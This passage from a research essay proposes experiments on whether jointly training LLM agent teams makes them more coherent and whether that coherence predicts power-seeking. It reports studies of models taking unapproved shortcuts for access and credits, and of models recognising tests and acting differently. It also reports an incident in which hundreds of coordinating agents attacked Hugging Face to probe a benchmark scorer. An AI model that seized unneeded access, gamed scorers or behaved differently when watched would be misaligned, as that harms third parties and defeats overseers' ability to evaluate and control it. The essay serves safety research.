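*Stronger-MAS* (2025) reports a much larger benefit from joint training on a path-planning task. Two agents trained separately solved 11% and 14.5% of the problems alone and 16% when combined, whereas two agents trained jointly solved 96%. Zarov and colleagues also cite an experiment by Park and others in which language models collaborated better when trained together than when trained separately. The benefit probably depends on how much each role has to adapt to the others. A study of coherence therefore needs at least one workflow where the roles depend heavily on one another and one where they don't. Otherwise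 a null result might be due more to the workflow than to joint training.

A developer who trains only the orchestrator, as Moonshot did, needs a different middle arm. *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025) compared training both a main agent and its sub-agent, training only the main agent, and training a single agent with no helper. Training both agents produced the highest rewards, and training a single agent produced the lowest. If coherence followed the same order, the comparison would show how much of that coherence depends on the sub-agents adapting too.

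### Matching compute

Multi-agent systems make many model calls, and extra calls help even when the agents don't cooperate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system had beaten a single pass through one model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model answered several times and a fixed rule combined its answers. That proportion may not hold more widely, since six of the nine studies were sceptical audits. In 14 comparisons from one study, five debating agents averaged 71.5%, which was better than a single pass (67.0%) but worse than a majority vote over five independent answers (74.7%).

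Resources are hard to match exactly, because two systems that use the same number of tokens can differ in time, cost or tool calls. Under the rule in *PACE*, researchers declare which resources they will match before seeing any results. A claim that the team gained something then requires a baseline that uses at least as much of those resources, and a claim that it gained nothing requires a baseline that uses no more. For example, if the jointly trained team uses 60,000 tokens per request, the single agent should get at least 60,000. If the single agent is still less coherent, a shortage of tokens can't be the reason. The same rule favours giving each separately trained agent at least as many updates as its jointly trained counterpart.

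Counting calls can understate what a team uses, because its agents spend tokens reading one another's messages. When $K$ agents talk for $T$ rounds and each reads the others' latest messages, their tokens would pay for about

$$k = KT + (T-1)\,K(K-1)\,r$$

independent answers, where $r$ is the share of an independent answer's tokens that the model writes instead of reads. For four agents, three rounds and $r = 0.5$, the team makes 12 calls but uses enough tokens for 24 answers. An ensemble with equal calls would get half the team's computation, so the researcher should also run one with equal tokens. Even the token counts can be unreliable for commercial models. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) matches the thinking budgets it requests from each model because it could not trust the numbers that came back.

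The ensemble also needs a rule for combining programs, because they can't be averaged like numbers. It could run all the programs on the same inputs and deliver one from the largest group that gives the same outputs. This rule uses no language model, so it adds regularity without adding an agent that could have a goal. Hägele and colleagues showed that combining answers lowers error-incoherence by itself, and we can use the ensemble to measure how much combining raises the main score.

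Talking can also make agents agree for poor reasons. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, five copies of a small Llama model debated multiple-choice questions. The copies agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. If training leads the coding agents to exchange more messages, some of the rise in coherence could come from this kind of conformity. The researcher can check by running the first and last checkpoints with the same limit on messages.

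### Training on random rewards

A reward that carries no information is worth testing as a control, because language models can improve a great deal under random rewards, as Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They used random rewards to train a partly trained OLMo-2 model that solved 20.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. The training prompts kept the instruction to solve a maths problem but had random text in place of the questions. The best of 32 runs reached 68.5% on real problems. When they replaced the instruction with random text as well, no run got above 23%.

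Mao and colleagues conclude that such training can bring out abilities the model already has. One explanation they review, which other researchers dispute, is that limiting the size of each update favours behaviour the model is already likely to produce. If this is even partly right, random rewards could make the coding agents' behaviour more regular, and so raise the coherence score, without selecting the team for any goal.

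For the control arm, the researcher can shuffle the real rewards within each group of attempts. If four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the shuffle might give the 1s to the second and third attempts instead. The control arm then has the same number of successes and the same size of advantages as the main arm, and lacks only the link between the reward and the program. Suppose the control arm's score rises from 0.40 to 0.44. Then 0.04 of the main arm's rise did not require information about which programs are good.

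A workflow search can use the same control. Before the search picks a parent, the researcher shuffles the scores among the candidate workflows, along with the records of which changes helped and which answers were right. The optimizer, the language model that writes the changes, still tends to favor some changes, such as adding a step that combines several answers. Any rise in coherence in this arm comes from those tendencies and not from selection.

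The researcher can't take the size of the random-reward effect from another study, because it depends heavily on the starting model. Early OLMo-2 checkpoints barely improved even when Mao and colleagues rewarded correct answers. The effect also varies from run to run. In one set of 16 runs from a checkpoint that solved 13.5% of the problems, the best run reached 80%, but the average gain was 4.5 points. The random arm therefore needs as many runs as the main arm, and the researcher should report all of them.

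### Mixing teams from different runs

Agents that train together can develop conventions that other agents don't share. In a game that Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) describe in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, two players each pick one of ten identical levers and earn a point if they pick the same one. A pair that trains together settles on a lever and always wins, but agents from different training runs have usually settled on different levers, so they match only one time in ten on average.

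The same happens in harder games. In Hanabi, a card game in which players give each other hints and can score up to 25 points, agents averaged 23.97 with their training partner and 2.52 with partners from other runs. One agent used a colour hint to tell its partner to discard the first card, but a partner from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), agents in a cooking game learned to signal by leaving an ingredient on the middle counter. With unfamiliar partners, they stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish. The jointly trained agents in *NestRL* (2026) succeeded every time with their training partners and 18.75% of the time with others.

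Researchers call this test cross-play and summarize it as a gap:

$$\text{gap} = \text{average score of intact teams} - \text{average score of mixed teams}$$

In the proposed experiment, the score is coherence instead of points. The researcher puts the manager and reviewer from run 1 with the coders from run 2, does the reverse, and averages the two results. The two coders stay together because they start out nearly identical and chance decides how they divide the work. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) explains that the random seed, the number that sets all the random choices in a run, determines which agent drifts towards which role. If the first coder in one run and the second coder in another had both come to write the interface, a team combining them would have nobody to write the calculations.

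*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) uses each training run in only one pairing, so eight runs give four independent pairs. If every run were paired with every other, one bad run would lower several results and make them depend on one another.

Language models may work almost as well with partners from other training runs as with their own, because they already share English and usually start from the same weights. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), simulated drivers from five separate runs did about as well together as with their own training partners. They had all started from one pretrained driver, and the training kept them close to it. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) found that Hanabi teams mixing two different language models scored between the two models' own levels. That is weaker evidence about joint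 training, because those models had never trained together and so had not developed private conventions.

If intact teams score 0.62 and teams mixed from different runs score 0.60, each agent keeps the shared goal when it joins a new team. If the mixed teams score 0.45, the researcher should first check which goal best predicts each intact team's behavior. Two runs may have settled on different goals, such as speed and short code, and their agents would conflict even if they understood each other well. If both intact teams pursue speed and the mixed team still scores 0.45, the coherence depends on conventions that only the original teammates share. That wouldn't refute the hypothesis, since such a team may act very much like one agent as long as its members stay together. But the goal would belong to that particular group, so testing its members in other teams could miss it.

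The researcher can also mix members from different stages of the same run. Luo and Li do this for pairs of robots. If $J_{10}$ is the score when only the first partner is the trained version, $J_{01}$ the score when only the second is, and $J_{00}$ and $J_{11}$ the scores when neither or both are, then

$$J_{11}-J_{00} = (J_{10}-J_{00}) + (J_{01}-J_{00}) + (J_{11}-J_{10}-J_{01}+J_{00})$$

The last term is the part of the gain that requires both trained partners. In one navigation task, a pair's score rose by 1.066 during training, but with the original partner, the trained version of the first robot scored 0.119 lower than its untrained version. For the coding team, suppose training only the coders raises coherence from 0.40 to 0.45, and training only the manager and reviewer raises it to 0.47. The total rise of 0.22 then splits into 0.05 from training the coders alone, 0.07 from training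 the manager and reviewer alone, and a joint part of 0.10.

### Removing an agent and changing the goal

A good prediction of ordinary behaviour could still reflect a fixed routine, so the experiment also needs to disrupt the team.

The researcher could disable one coder after the first draft and see how the other agents respond. If the team's goal is a fast program, the manager should give the speed-critical work to the remaining coder and let less important features wait. The researcher can estimate how bad the result would be if nobody reacted by replaying the other agents' actions from an undisturbed run. Suppose the team normally meets the speed target in 80% of runs, but with a coder missing it meets the target in 30% when nobody reacts and 60% when the others are free to react. The team has recovered (60 − 30)/(80 − 30), or 0.6, of the loss. If the starting team recovered only 0.2,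 optimization has made the team better at finding another way to reach its goal.

The researcher has to score each recovery for every goal on the list. For example, a team might recover by delivering something that works but is slow, which suggests that its goal is to deliver rather than to be fast. The disruptions should also be of kinds that never occurred during optimization, such as a coder who keeps replying but misunderstands the request. If agents timed out during optimization, a workflow search might have added an instruction for the manager to reassign work when that happens, and the team would then recover without pursuing any goal.

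Replacing an agent tests something slightly different from disabling it. In *TeamTR* (2026), researchers replaced the smallest of three models in a trained team with a newer, larger one, and the team's score on the AIME24 maths problems immediately fell by 18%. The score recovered gradually, but only with further training. When the researchers first adjusted the new model to the team on 500 sample contexts, most of the drop disappeared, so the cause was apparently how the model communicated rather than its ability. For the coding team, the best replacement is the starting version of the same agent, which knows the message format but has had no joint training.

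The other test is to change the goal after training. The client, who has always wanted fast programs, now asks for the shortest possible code even if it runs slowly, and the researcher tells only the manager. At least three outcomes are possible. The whole team may switch, so that the new goal predicts its decisions as well as the old one did, which would show a general ability to act together on whatever goal it receives. The team may keep writing fast code despite the request, which would be the clearest sign that training had given it a goal of its own. Or the manager may ask for short code while the reviewer keeps returning slow programs, which would mean that the earlier coherence came from separate habits that happened to agree. The researcher also has to run this test on the starting team, because even untrained agents sometimes ignore instructions.

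### Choosing the tasks

The researcher needs separate sets of requests for optimizing the team, fitting the measures, and computing the final scores. Some of the final requests should be of kinds the team never trained on, such as requests for accounting tools if it trained on schedulers and games. A rise in goal-directedness that appears on new schedulers but not on accounting tools suggests that the team has learned the benchmark.

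Picking the best of many candidates inflates its score even when all of them are equally good. Suppose a workflow search tries 20 workflows that would all score 0.50 in the long run, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.03. The highest measurement will average about 0.56, so a researcher who compares it with the blank workflow's 0.50 will report an improvement that doesn't exist. Measuring the chosen workflow again on requests that weren't used to choose it avoids this error. Joint training has the same problem whenever developers keep the best checkpoint. Zeng and colleagues wanted to know whether their teams got worse after their best checkpoint, so they chose the peak on one set of problems and measured the decline on another. If they had used the same problems for both, a peak chosen partly by luck would have made scores appear to decline even if the teams hadn't gotten worse.

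Task difficulty has to stay fixed too, since both MEG and error-incoherence change with it. The researcher should test every checkpoint on the same 100 requests. These requests become easier for the team as it improves, so the researcher should also group them by how often the starting team succeeds and report each group separately. The grouping should use extra runs that don't count towards the scores. Otherwise, requests on which the starting team was merely unlucky would be grouped with the difficult ones, and the team would then seem to improve on them.

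Joint training will probably also raise grades more than separate training does, so greater capability could explain part of the 0.07. One check is to compare checkpoints with equal grades. For example, if the separately trained team's sixth checkpoint earns the same grades as the jointly trained team's fourth, those two should also be compared. If the jointly trained team is still more coherent, grades can't explain that difference.

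### Counting what is independent

Thousands of runs of one trained team provide much evidence about that team but little about the training method. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) used ten independently trained agents per condition, because a single training run mixes the effect of a method with chance variation in that run. Such repetition is still unusual for teams of language models. Zeng and colleagues trained each of their 36 combinations of task, model size, workflow and weight sharing once, and *TeamGym* (2026) reports results from only one seed for its joint training of two models.

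Four seeds are enough for a pilot but too few to settle whether joint training caused the rise. Suppose the researcher trains four teams jointly and four separately, in pairs that start from the same seed, and the joint team is ahead by 0.12, 0.09, 0.05 and 0.02. The average difference is 0.07, but the 95% confidence interval, calculated in the usual way for four differences, runs from almost exactly zero to 0.14. A sign-flip test, which calculates how often differences this large would arise if each were equally likely to be positive or negative, leads to a similar conclusion. Four differences have 16 possible patterns of signs, and in two of them all the signs are the same, so the p-value can never be lower than 2/16, or 0.125. With eight pairs, the lowest possible value is 2/256, or 0.008. Luo and Li used 12 pairs in their main confirmation runs.

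Checkpoints from one run add less than they seem to, because each grows out of the one before, and a run that starts well tends to stay ahead. If the scores of $m$ checkpoints have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, they are worth about

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent measurements of the run's average level. Six checkpoints with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 1.2. The simplest safe analysis reduces each run to one number, such as the change from its first checkpoint to its last, and compares those numbers between arms. The checkpoints in between still show whether the rise was gradual or sudden.

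No single measure is adequate, so the researcher should report several together: the fit of every listed goal, the ratio of performance to capability, bias and variance separately, synergy and redundancy, the number of agents that contributed, and the grade. With so many measures, some will rise by chance, so the researcher should name one as the main result in advance and correct the others for multiple comparisons. The Holm correction, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses, compares the smallest of $n$ p-values with 0.05/$n$, the next with 0.05/($n$ − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. If four measures have p-values of 0.004, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.4, only the first is significant, because 0.02 is above 0.05/3.

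### What it would cost

At full size, with 5 arms, 4 seeds, 6 checkpoints, 100 tasks and 30 samples of each task, the experiment takes

$$5 \times 4 \times 6 \times 100 \times 30 = 360{,}000$$

runs of a whole system. The 30 samples follow Hägele and colleagues, who found that number sufficient for stable estimates of bias and variance. At an assumed 10 cents per run, the measurements would cost $36,000, and at a dollar per run $360,000. Training is extra. The joint training in *TeamGym* took 5,120 runs, so 16 training runs of that size (four arms with four seeds, since the ensemble needs no training) would add about 82,000.

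The full grid spends its budget badly. It has too few seeds, measures the same starting team again and again, and gives six checkpoints to an ensemble that never changes. It also leaves out the mixed teams and the two disruption tests. A staged version does better:

| Stage | What to run | System runs | Continue if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Starting team, then the last checkpoint of the joint and separate arms; 4 seeds, 10 samples | 9,000 | The joint arm's score rises clearly |
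| Main comparison | Last checkpoint of the four trained arms with 8 new seeds, plus the ensemble and the two starting systems; 30 samples | 105,000 | The joint arm rises more than the separate arm |
| Mixed teams | Four pairs of joint runs, mixed both ways; 30 samples | 24,000 | |
| Removed agent and changed goal | Starting team, then the last checkpoint of the joint and separate arms; 8 seeds, 10 samples | 34,000 | |
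| Course of the rise | Four checkpoints in between for the joint and separate arms; 8 seeds, 10 samples | 64,000 | |

The total before training is 236,000 runs. The main comparison uses new seeds so that a lucky pilot doesn't count as confirmation. The extra seeds raise the number of training runs from 16 to 40. At 5,120 runs each, these bring the overall total to about 441,000 runs, almost the same as for the full grid. That total covers twice as many seeds and three more tests than the full grid, and a researcher whose pilot shows no rise can stop after about a tenth of the runs. The estimate is rough, since Zhang notes that running the agents takes up most of the time in training, and long software projects take far longer than the tasks in *TeamGym*.

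Starting with workflow search would be cheaper. A 20-round AFlow search reportedly costs about $44, so 24 searches would cost about $1,060, not including the measurements. Eight would optimize for the team's final grade, eight for separate scores for each role, and eight for shuffled scores. Because the models stay the same, the results would apply only to changes in how the team is arranged. A clear answer would still help a developer decide whether the more expensive experiment is worthwhile.

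### Deciding in advance what would count

Before the main comparison, the researcher should publish the decision rules, including the smallest difference that would matter, say 0.05. The result supports the hypothesis if the joint arm's average lead over the separate arm is at least 0.05 and its 95% confidence interval lies above zero. It counts against the hypothesis if the whole interval lies below 0.05. Any other result is undecided. If eight pairs vary as much as the four in the example did, the interval will extend about 0.04 either side of the average, so a lead of 0.07 would support the hypothesis and a lead of zero would count against it.

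Other patterns would change the meaning of a positive result, or cancel it:

| Pattern | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Random rewards raise the score as much as real ones | Training made habits more regular; evidence against |
| The single agent's score rises as much as the team's | The effect isn't specific to teams |
| The ensemble reaches the trained team's score | Repetition could explain the result; undecided |
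| The rise disappears on unfamiliar kinds of request | The team fitted the benchmark; evidence against a general goal |
| One agent comes to do nearly all the work | The system became more like one agent by ceasing to be a team |
| The best-fitting goal differs from one late checkpoint to the next | Each checkpoint may be coherent, but the team has no lasting goal |
| The team compensates for a lost agent better than the starting team and the separate arm do | Strong additional support |

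The hardest result to interpret would be a lead of 0.07 on the main score with no improvement in how the team copes with losing an agent. A single goal would then predict the team's ordinary decisions better, but the team would be no better at reaching that goal when its usual route was blocked. Under the rules, this result should count as evidence of more regular teamwork and leave the hypothesis undecided.

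## Would coherence on benchmarks predict power-seeking in deployment?

The experiment may show that joint training makes the coding team more coherent. That would be a safety problem if more coherent teams are more likely to take resources, access or influence they don't need. The evidence that they are comes from arguments, tests of single agents and one large incident.

### From having a goal to wanting power

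Money, computing power and access help with many different goals, and switching an AI system off makes almost any goal harder for it to reach. The instrumental convergence thesis follows from this. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes the thesis as the claim that agents who choose effective means to their goals are by default likely to preserve themselves and acquire resources.

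Suppose, for example, that a system can bring about one outcome with the rights it already has, and three others if it gets administrator rights. If we know nothing about its goal, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a 75% chance that it needs administrator rights. If those rights allowed 99 other outcomes instead of three, the chance would be 99%.

The argument is weak where it assumes that "we know nothing about its goal", because developers don't pick a team's goal at random. They select for goals that the team can reach with what they have given it. If the coding team's only goal is a fast scheduler by Friday, seeking administrator rights may just slow it down. A goal can also include limits. If a team aims to write fast programs without touching anything the client hasn't offered, it should take less as it becomes more coherent. Greater coherence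 could therefore increase or decrease power-seeking, depending on the goal.

Experiments on single agents support part of the thesis. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave ten models seven office-style computer tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running when its budget falls short. Each task had an official route and a shortcut, such as moving credits from another team without approval. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). They took it in 37 of 210 runs when the researchers blocked the official route, up from 4 of 210. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. In two further versions, the rules permitted the shortcut, and the models took it in about 8% of runs when it helped with the task and 0.5% when it didn't.

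The last comparison matters most here because it shows that models responded to how useful the extra access was. But two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that their results don't by themselves confirm the thesis, and they found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) offers a hint that persistence matters for power-seeking. Seven models administered a simulated Linux computer, and power-seeking appeared in 8.7% of the tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. The extra chances to misbehave in longer tasks probably don't explain the whole difference. If short tasks took about four turns and the risk per turn were constant, we would expect only about 4.4% in the long ones. Grok 4 Fast, which usually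 gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns, showed no power-seeking in 400 tasks. But it completed fewer than half of them, so a developer could not simply copy its lack of persistence.

### The same steps for a team

For a team, each step of the argument works a little differently.

First, the team needs a goal that outlasts the request. If every agent starts afresh with each request, an administrator account gained today will be of little use tomorrow unless the agents keep a record of it, for example in a shared file of notes.

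An agent also has to notice the opportunity, which is more likely in a larger group. If each agent independently has a 5% chance of coming across a spare password, the chance that at least one does is 19% for four agents and over 99% for a hundred.

Then the agent that found the password has to tell a teammate that can use it. If a coder sees the password but carries on with its ticket, the team gains nothing. Coherence probably matters most at this step, because a coherent team gets information to the members that need it.

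Finally, members can object, and a reviewer that refuses to approve anything built with borrowed rights may stop the whole team. But objections can get lost, as they did in the organizations that Shen and colleagues studied, and optimization might remove an agent whose objections lower the team's grade. Coherence should therefore predict power-seeking better when taking power requires several agents than when one agent can do it alone.

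### What the benchmark leaves out

A benchmark gives the team its goal and ends within hours. A high coherence score for the goal of passing tests shows that the team pursues that goal when told to. It is much weaker evidence of what the team would do with a vague instruction, a month to work and nobody checking.

Most benchmarks also contain no resources or access worth acquiring. If the only server is an empty sandbox, the most and least coherent teams will both acquire nothing, so their runs provide no evidence about whether coherence is linked to power-seeking.

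Another problem is that AI systems may recognize a test and behave differently in it. The most recent figures come from *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which showed 12 models transcripts from a set of 746 (413 from tests and 333 from real use) and asked whether each was a test. Its measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each scored higher than their predecessors.

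These numbers depend on the method. For example, all the models tended to see conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as real use, so a different mix of transcripts could change the ranking. Li and colleagues also asked the models the question directly, so they regard the results as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, provided the models answered honestly.

Models that recognize a test don't always change their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study that found a compliance gap of more than 1% in only five of 25 models, and another in which models' explicit remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. But *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which reasoning about being tested reduced covert actions, and removing that reasoning increased them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside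 evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often talked about being tested.

The main danger in a study of checkpoints is that the system's recognition of tests changes during optimization. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test rose from 20% to 80% over its training. If the coding team changed similarly, its later checkpoints might take less unneeded access in tests because they recognized the tests. Coherence would rise, measured power-seeking would fall, and a researcher might conclude that coherence makes teams safer. The effect could be larger in a team because one agent can alert the rest. If each of four agents independently has a 10% chance of noticing, at least one will notice 34% of the time. Researchers should measure recognition at every checkpoint,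 using the team's own transcripts.

Deployment also adds things that tests lack. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues list live users, lasting institutions, long-running memory, coordination between agents and irreversible consequences. Azarm and colleagues chained ten tasks into one conversation to imitate a longer job, but allowed at most 25 turns per task. They suggest running future tests for days or weeks. A team in deployment may meet outside agents, and no benchmark score for the original four agents measures the larger group they might form.

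### Steady pursuit or accident

One view is that the worst outcomes require goal-directedness. A team of agents might obtain administrator rights through a slip. To keep them after the client changes the passwords and audits the accounts, the team has to notice each obstacle and find a way around it. A team with no steady aim is unlikely to do that for long. On this view, a coherence score is useful even if it doesn't predict which teams will seek power, because a low score would indicate that sustained power-seeking is less likely.

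Hägele and colleagues, by contrast, forecast that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, because variance made up more of the error when models reasoned for longer. But a group of agents can acquire a lot of resources by accident. If fifty agents each open a temporary account and half of them forget to close it, the group ends up with 25 accounts it doesn't need. Or ten teams of agents might share a pool of computing time, each reserving a little extra because the others do, until none is left for anyone else. No agent in these examples is seeking power, and a coherence score for the whole group could be close to zero.

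How researchers define power-seeking affects which of these cases they notice. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of communities of language-model agents, separates power-seeking from self-preservation. An agent that attacks others when it already has plenty is seeking power, while one that attacks to get the minimum it needs to survive is preserving itself. A community whose members all attacked only to survive could be very destructive without any power-seeking in this sense.

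The two views predict different patterns, which a researcher could test. If steady pursuit is the main danger, coherent teams should be the ones that keep access they don't need and regain it after losing it. If accidents are the main danger, the amount of leftover access should depend on how many agents there are and how carelessly they work, and have little relation to coherence.

### Seven hundred agents attack Hugging Face

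In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, intending each to work alone. About 1,200 found one another and posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after spending six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI models. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model.

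Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, and they wanted the benchmark's automated scorer to pass them anyway. Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour:

| Reason the agent expressed (it could have several) | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
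| Solutions to tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| A broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed to carry out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The agents often had no clear idea how access to Hugging Face would help them and hoped to find something useful there. This behavior is very close to what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts.

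The incident also looks like an accident. It resulted from faulty tasks and a shared system that failed to keep the agents apart. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had reached their answers. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could already have passed without attacking anyone.

The group was fairly well organized. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on to others. Agents named owners for shared files, called for holds and vetoes, and eventually signed messages so others could check who sent them. But the system didn't always work. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came. Others ignored holds or overwrote one another's work.

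The best evidence that the agents had a collective goal is that some gave up their own chances for the group. Agents acting as recruiters persuaded others to risk ruining their own tasks by running experiments that would help the group learn about the scorer. The group also changed course together. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it.

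But separate goals could explain much of this. Nearly identical agents with the same kind of problem would find the same information useful even if each pursued only its own task. Several volunteers thought their own tasks were already lost, so they had little to give up. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment cancelled its own when it judged the risk to its task too high. However, one agent agreed to end its run after others pressed it to, even though it had a very large budget left. Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine how that attempt turned out.

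The incident included something like the test of removing an agent. Early on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, for reasons the investigators don't know, and activity fell sharply. All eleven of the attack's leading coordinators had stopped by then, but so many ordinary members had stopped too that we can't tell how well the group would have coped with losing only its coordinators.

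None of this tests whether optimizing a system as a whole makes it more coherent. ExploitGym set each agent its own task, and there was no earlier version of the group for comparison. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had sometimes included collaboration. This might explain a good deal, but it was outside the investigation's scope. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. They found it made errors and worry it may have exaggerated how coordinated the agents were.

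The incident is an imperfect guide to deployment too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and says they were running with reduced safeguards. In its longer technical report, OpenAI states that its production guardrails would have identified the incident as unsafe. Still, OpenAI traced the behaviour back to May, so this was not a one-off. The news site CyberScoop reported in August 2026 that OpenAI called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security.

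Someone with access to the transcripts could fit two models to the decisions of July 8 to 10, one with a shared goal and one with a separate goal for each agent, and see which better predicts what the agents did on July 11. Decisions by agents that still had a good chance of passing alone would be the most informative.

### Testing the link directly

To test whether coherence predicts power-seeking, a researcher can put many teams in a simulated company where they can get access they don't need. For example, a coding team might need one account and ten hours of computing time, but also be able to use an administrator account and another department's computing credits.

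The researcher can follow Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues in varying whether the extra access helps with the task and whether the rules allow it. A team that coherently pursues fast programs should take the access more often when doing so makes programs faster. If the team takes useless access just as often, it is probably acting out of habit, like the model that kept picking up keys when there was no door.

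The measure has to cover the whole system. One possibility is

$$E = \sum_r w_r \max(0,\; A_r - N_r)$$

where $A_r$ is the amount of resource $r$ that the team controls, $N_r$ is the amount the task needs, and $w_r$ is a weight that the researcher fixes in advance. If the team ends up with three accounts and 14 hours of computing time, and the weights are 5 per account and 1 per hour, $E$ is 5 × 2 + 1 × 4, or 14.

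Access should be counted for the team as a whole, because adding up what each agent holds would give the wrong answer. If two agents have the same password, the sum counts one account twice. If one coder knows a server's password and another can reach its login page, the team controls the server although neither coder does, and a tester who examined them separately would record no excess access. The researcher should also count again some time after the job ends, when the team no longer needs the access, because keeping it then is hard to explain as caution about the task.

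Counting what the team controls is more reliable than asking a language model to spot power-seeking. In *SysAdmin*, a model serving as judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, and people confirmed 40 of these. The corrected rates ranged from zero to 5.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for about 22 of the 40 cases. Azarm and colleagues attribute some of that model's flagged behaviour to hallucination, since it would start on the next task in the queue and make up the instructions. As a check, they also told a model to acquire privileges and resist shutdown, and the judge flagged all 40 of those runs. A study of teams should include a similar check to show that its measure can detect power-seeking.

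The researcher can then fit an equation such as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + bC + cK + dM$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a team takes unneeded access in the simulated company, $C$ is its coherence on the benchmark and $K$ is its capability. $M$ is the rate of unneeded access we would expect from its members' separate tests. If four members each take unneeded access in 1% of their own runs, and they act independently, at least one will do so in $1 - 0.99^4$, or 3.9%, of team runs. If the team takes unneeded access in 10% of runs, the members' separate scores don't account for the difference.

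Coherence has predictive validity if including $C$ improves predictions for teams that the researcher didn't use to fit the equation. The researcher should fit the equation separately for the versions where the access is useful and where it is useless, because coherence ought to matter more when the access is useful. The goal matters too, so teams trained to respect limits on access need their own comparison.

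This takes many teams as well as many runs. With eight teams, the correlation between coherence and power-seeking has to exceed about 0.71 to reach the usual 5% threshold, so a researcher using the eight joint-training runs proposed earlier could detect only a very strong link. With 40 teams, a correlation of 0.31 is enough. The benchmark and the simulated company are both artificial settings, so the researcher would also need to count unneeded access the same way in the logs of deployed teams before claiming that the benchmark predicts anything about deployment.

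### When the behaviour is rare

If a team takes unneeded access in 1 of every 1,000 runs, the chance of seeing this at least once in 300 runs is

$$1 - 0.999^{300} \approx 0.26$$

Suppose a team of AI agents seeks power in one of every 1,000 runs. A researcher who tests the team 300 times has about a three-in-four chance of seeing no cases, and would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If 300 runs produce no cases, they show only that the rate is probably below 1%. A company that ran this team a million times would see about a thousand cases.

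Comparing two teams is harder still. The researcher needs about 23,500 runs of each team to have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 1 in 1,000 from a rate of 2 in 1,000. Making the behaviour more common would greatly reduce that number. If a more tempting version of the company raised the rates to 10% and 20%, about 200 runs of each team would be enough. That would require a hundredfold increase in the rates, though, and blocking the official route in *Instrumental Choices* made the shortcut only about nine times as common. A ninefold increase in both rates would still cut the number to about 2,600 runs of each team.

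Temptation could change which teams look dangerous. A team that takes extra access only when it's stuck might be harmless on ordinary days, while another takes a little whenever it can. The researcher can check for this by testing the teams at several levels of temptation. If their ranking stays the same from the strongest level down to the weakest one that still produces some cases of power-seeking, it's more reasonable to expect that ranking in deployment.

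All of these calculations assume that one run doesn't affect another. That assumption failed badly in the Hugging Face incident, where an agent's chance of joining the attack depended on what other agents had already found and posted. Suppose 1 agent in 1,000 discovers how to contact the others, and most of those it reaches join in. In 300 separate sandboxes, a researcher would at worst see a lone agent with nobody to contact. If 1,000 agents share one system, there is a 63% chance that at least one makes the discovery, and hundreds more may join in.

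To measure this kind of risk, the researcher has to run a whole population of agents in a shared environment and treat each population as a single observation. Thirty populations of 1,000 agents each would take 30,000 agent runs but provide only 30 data points.
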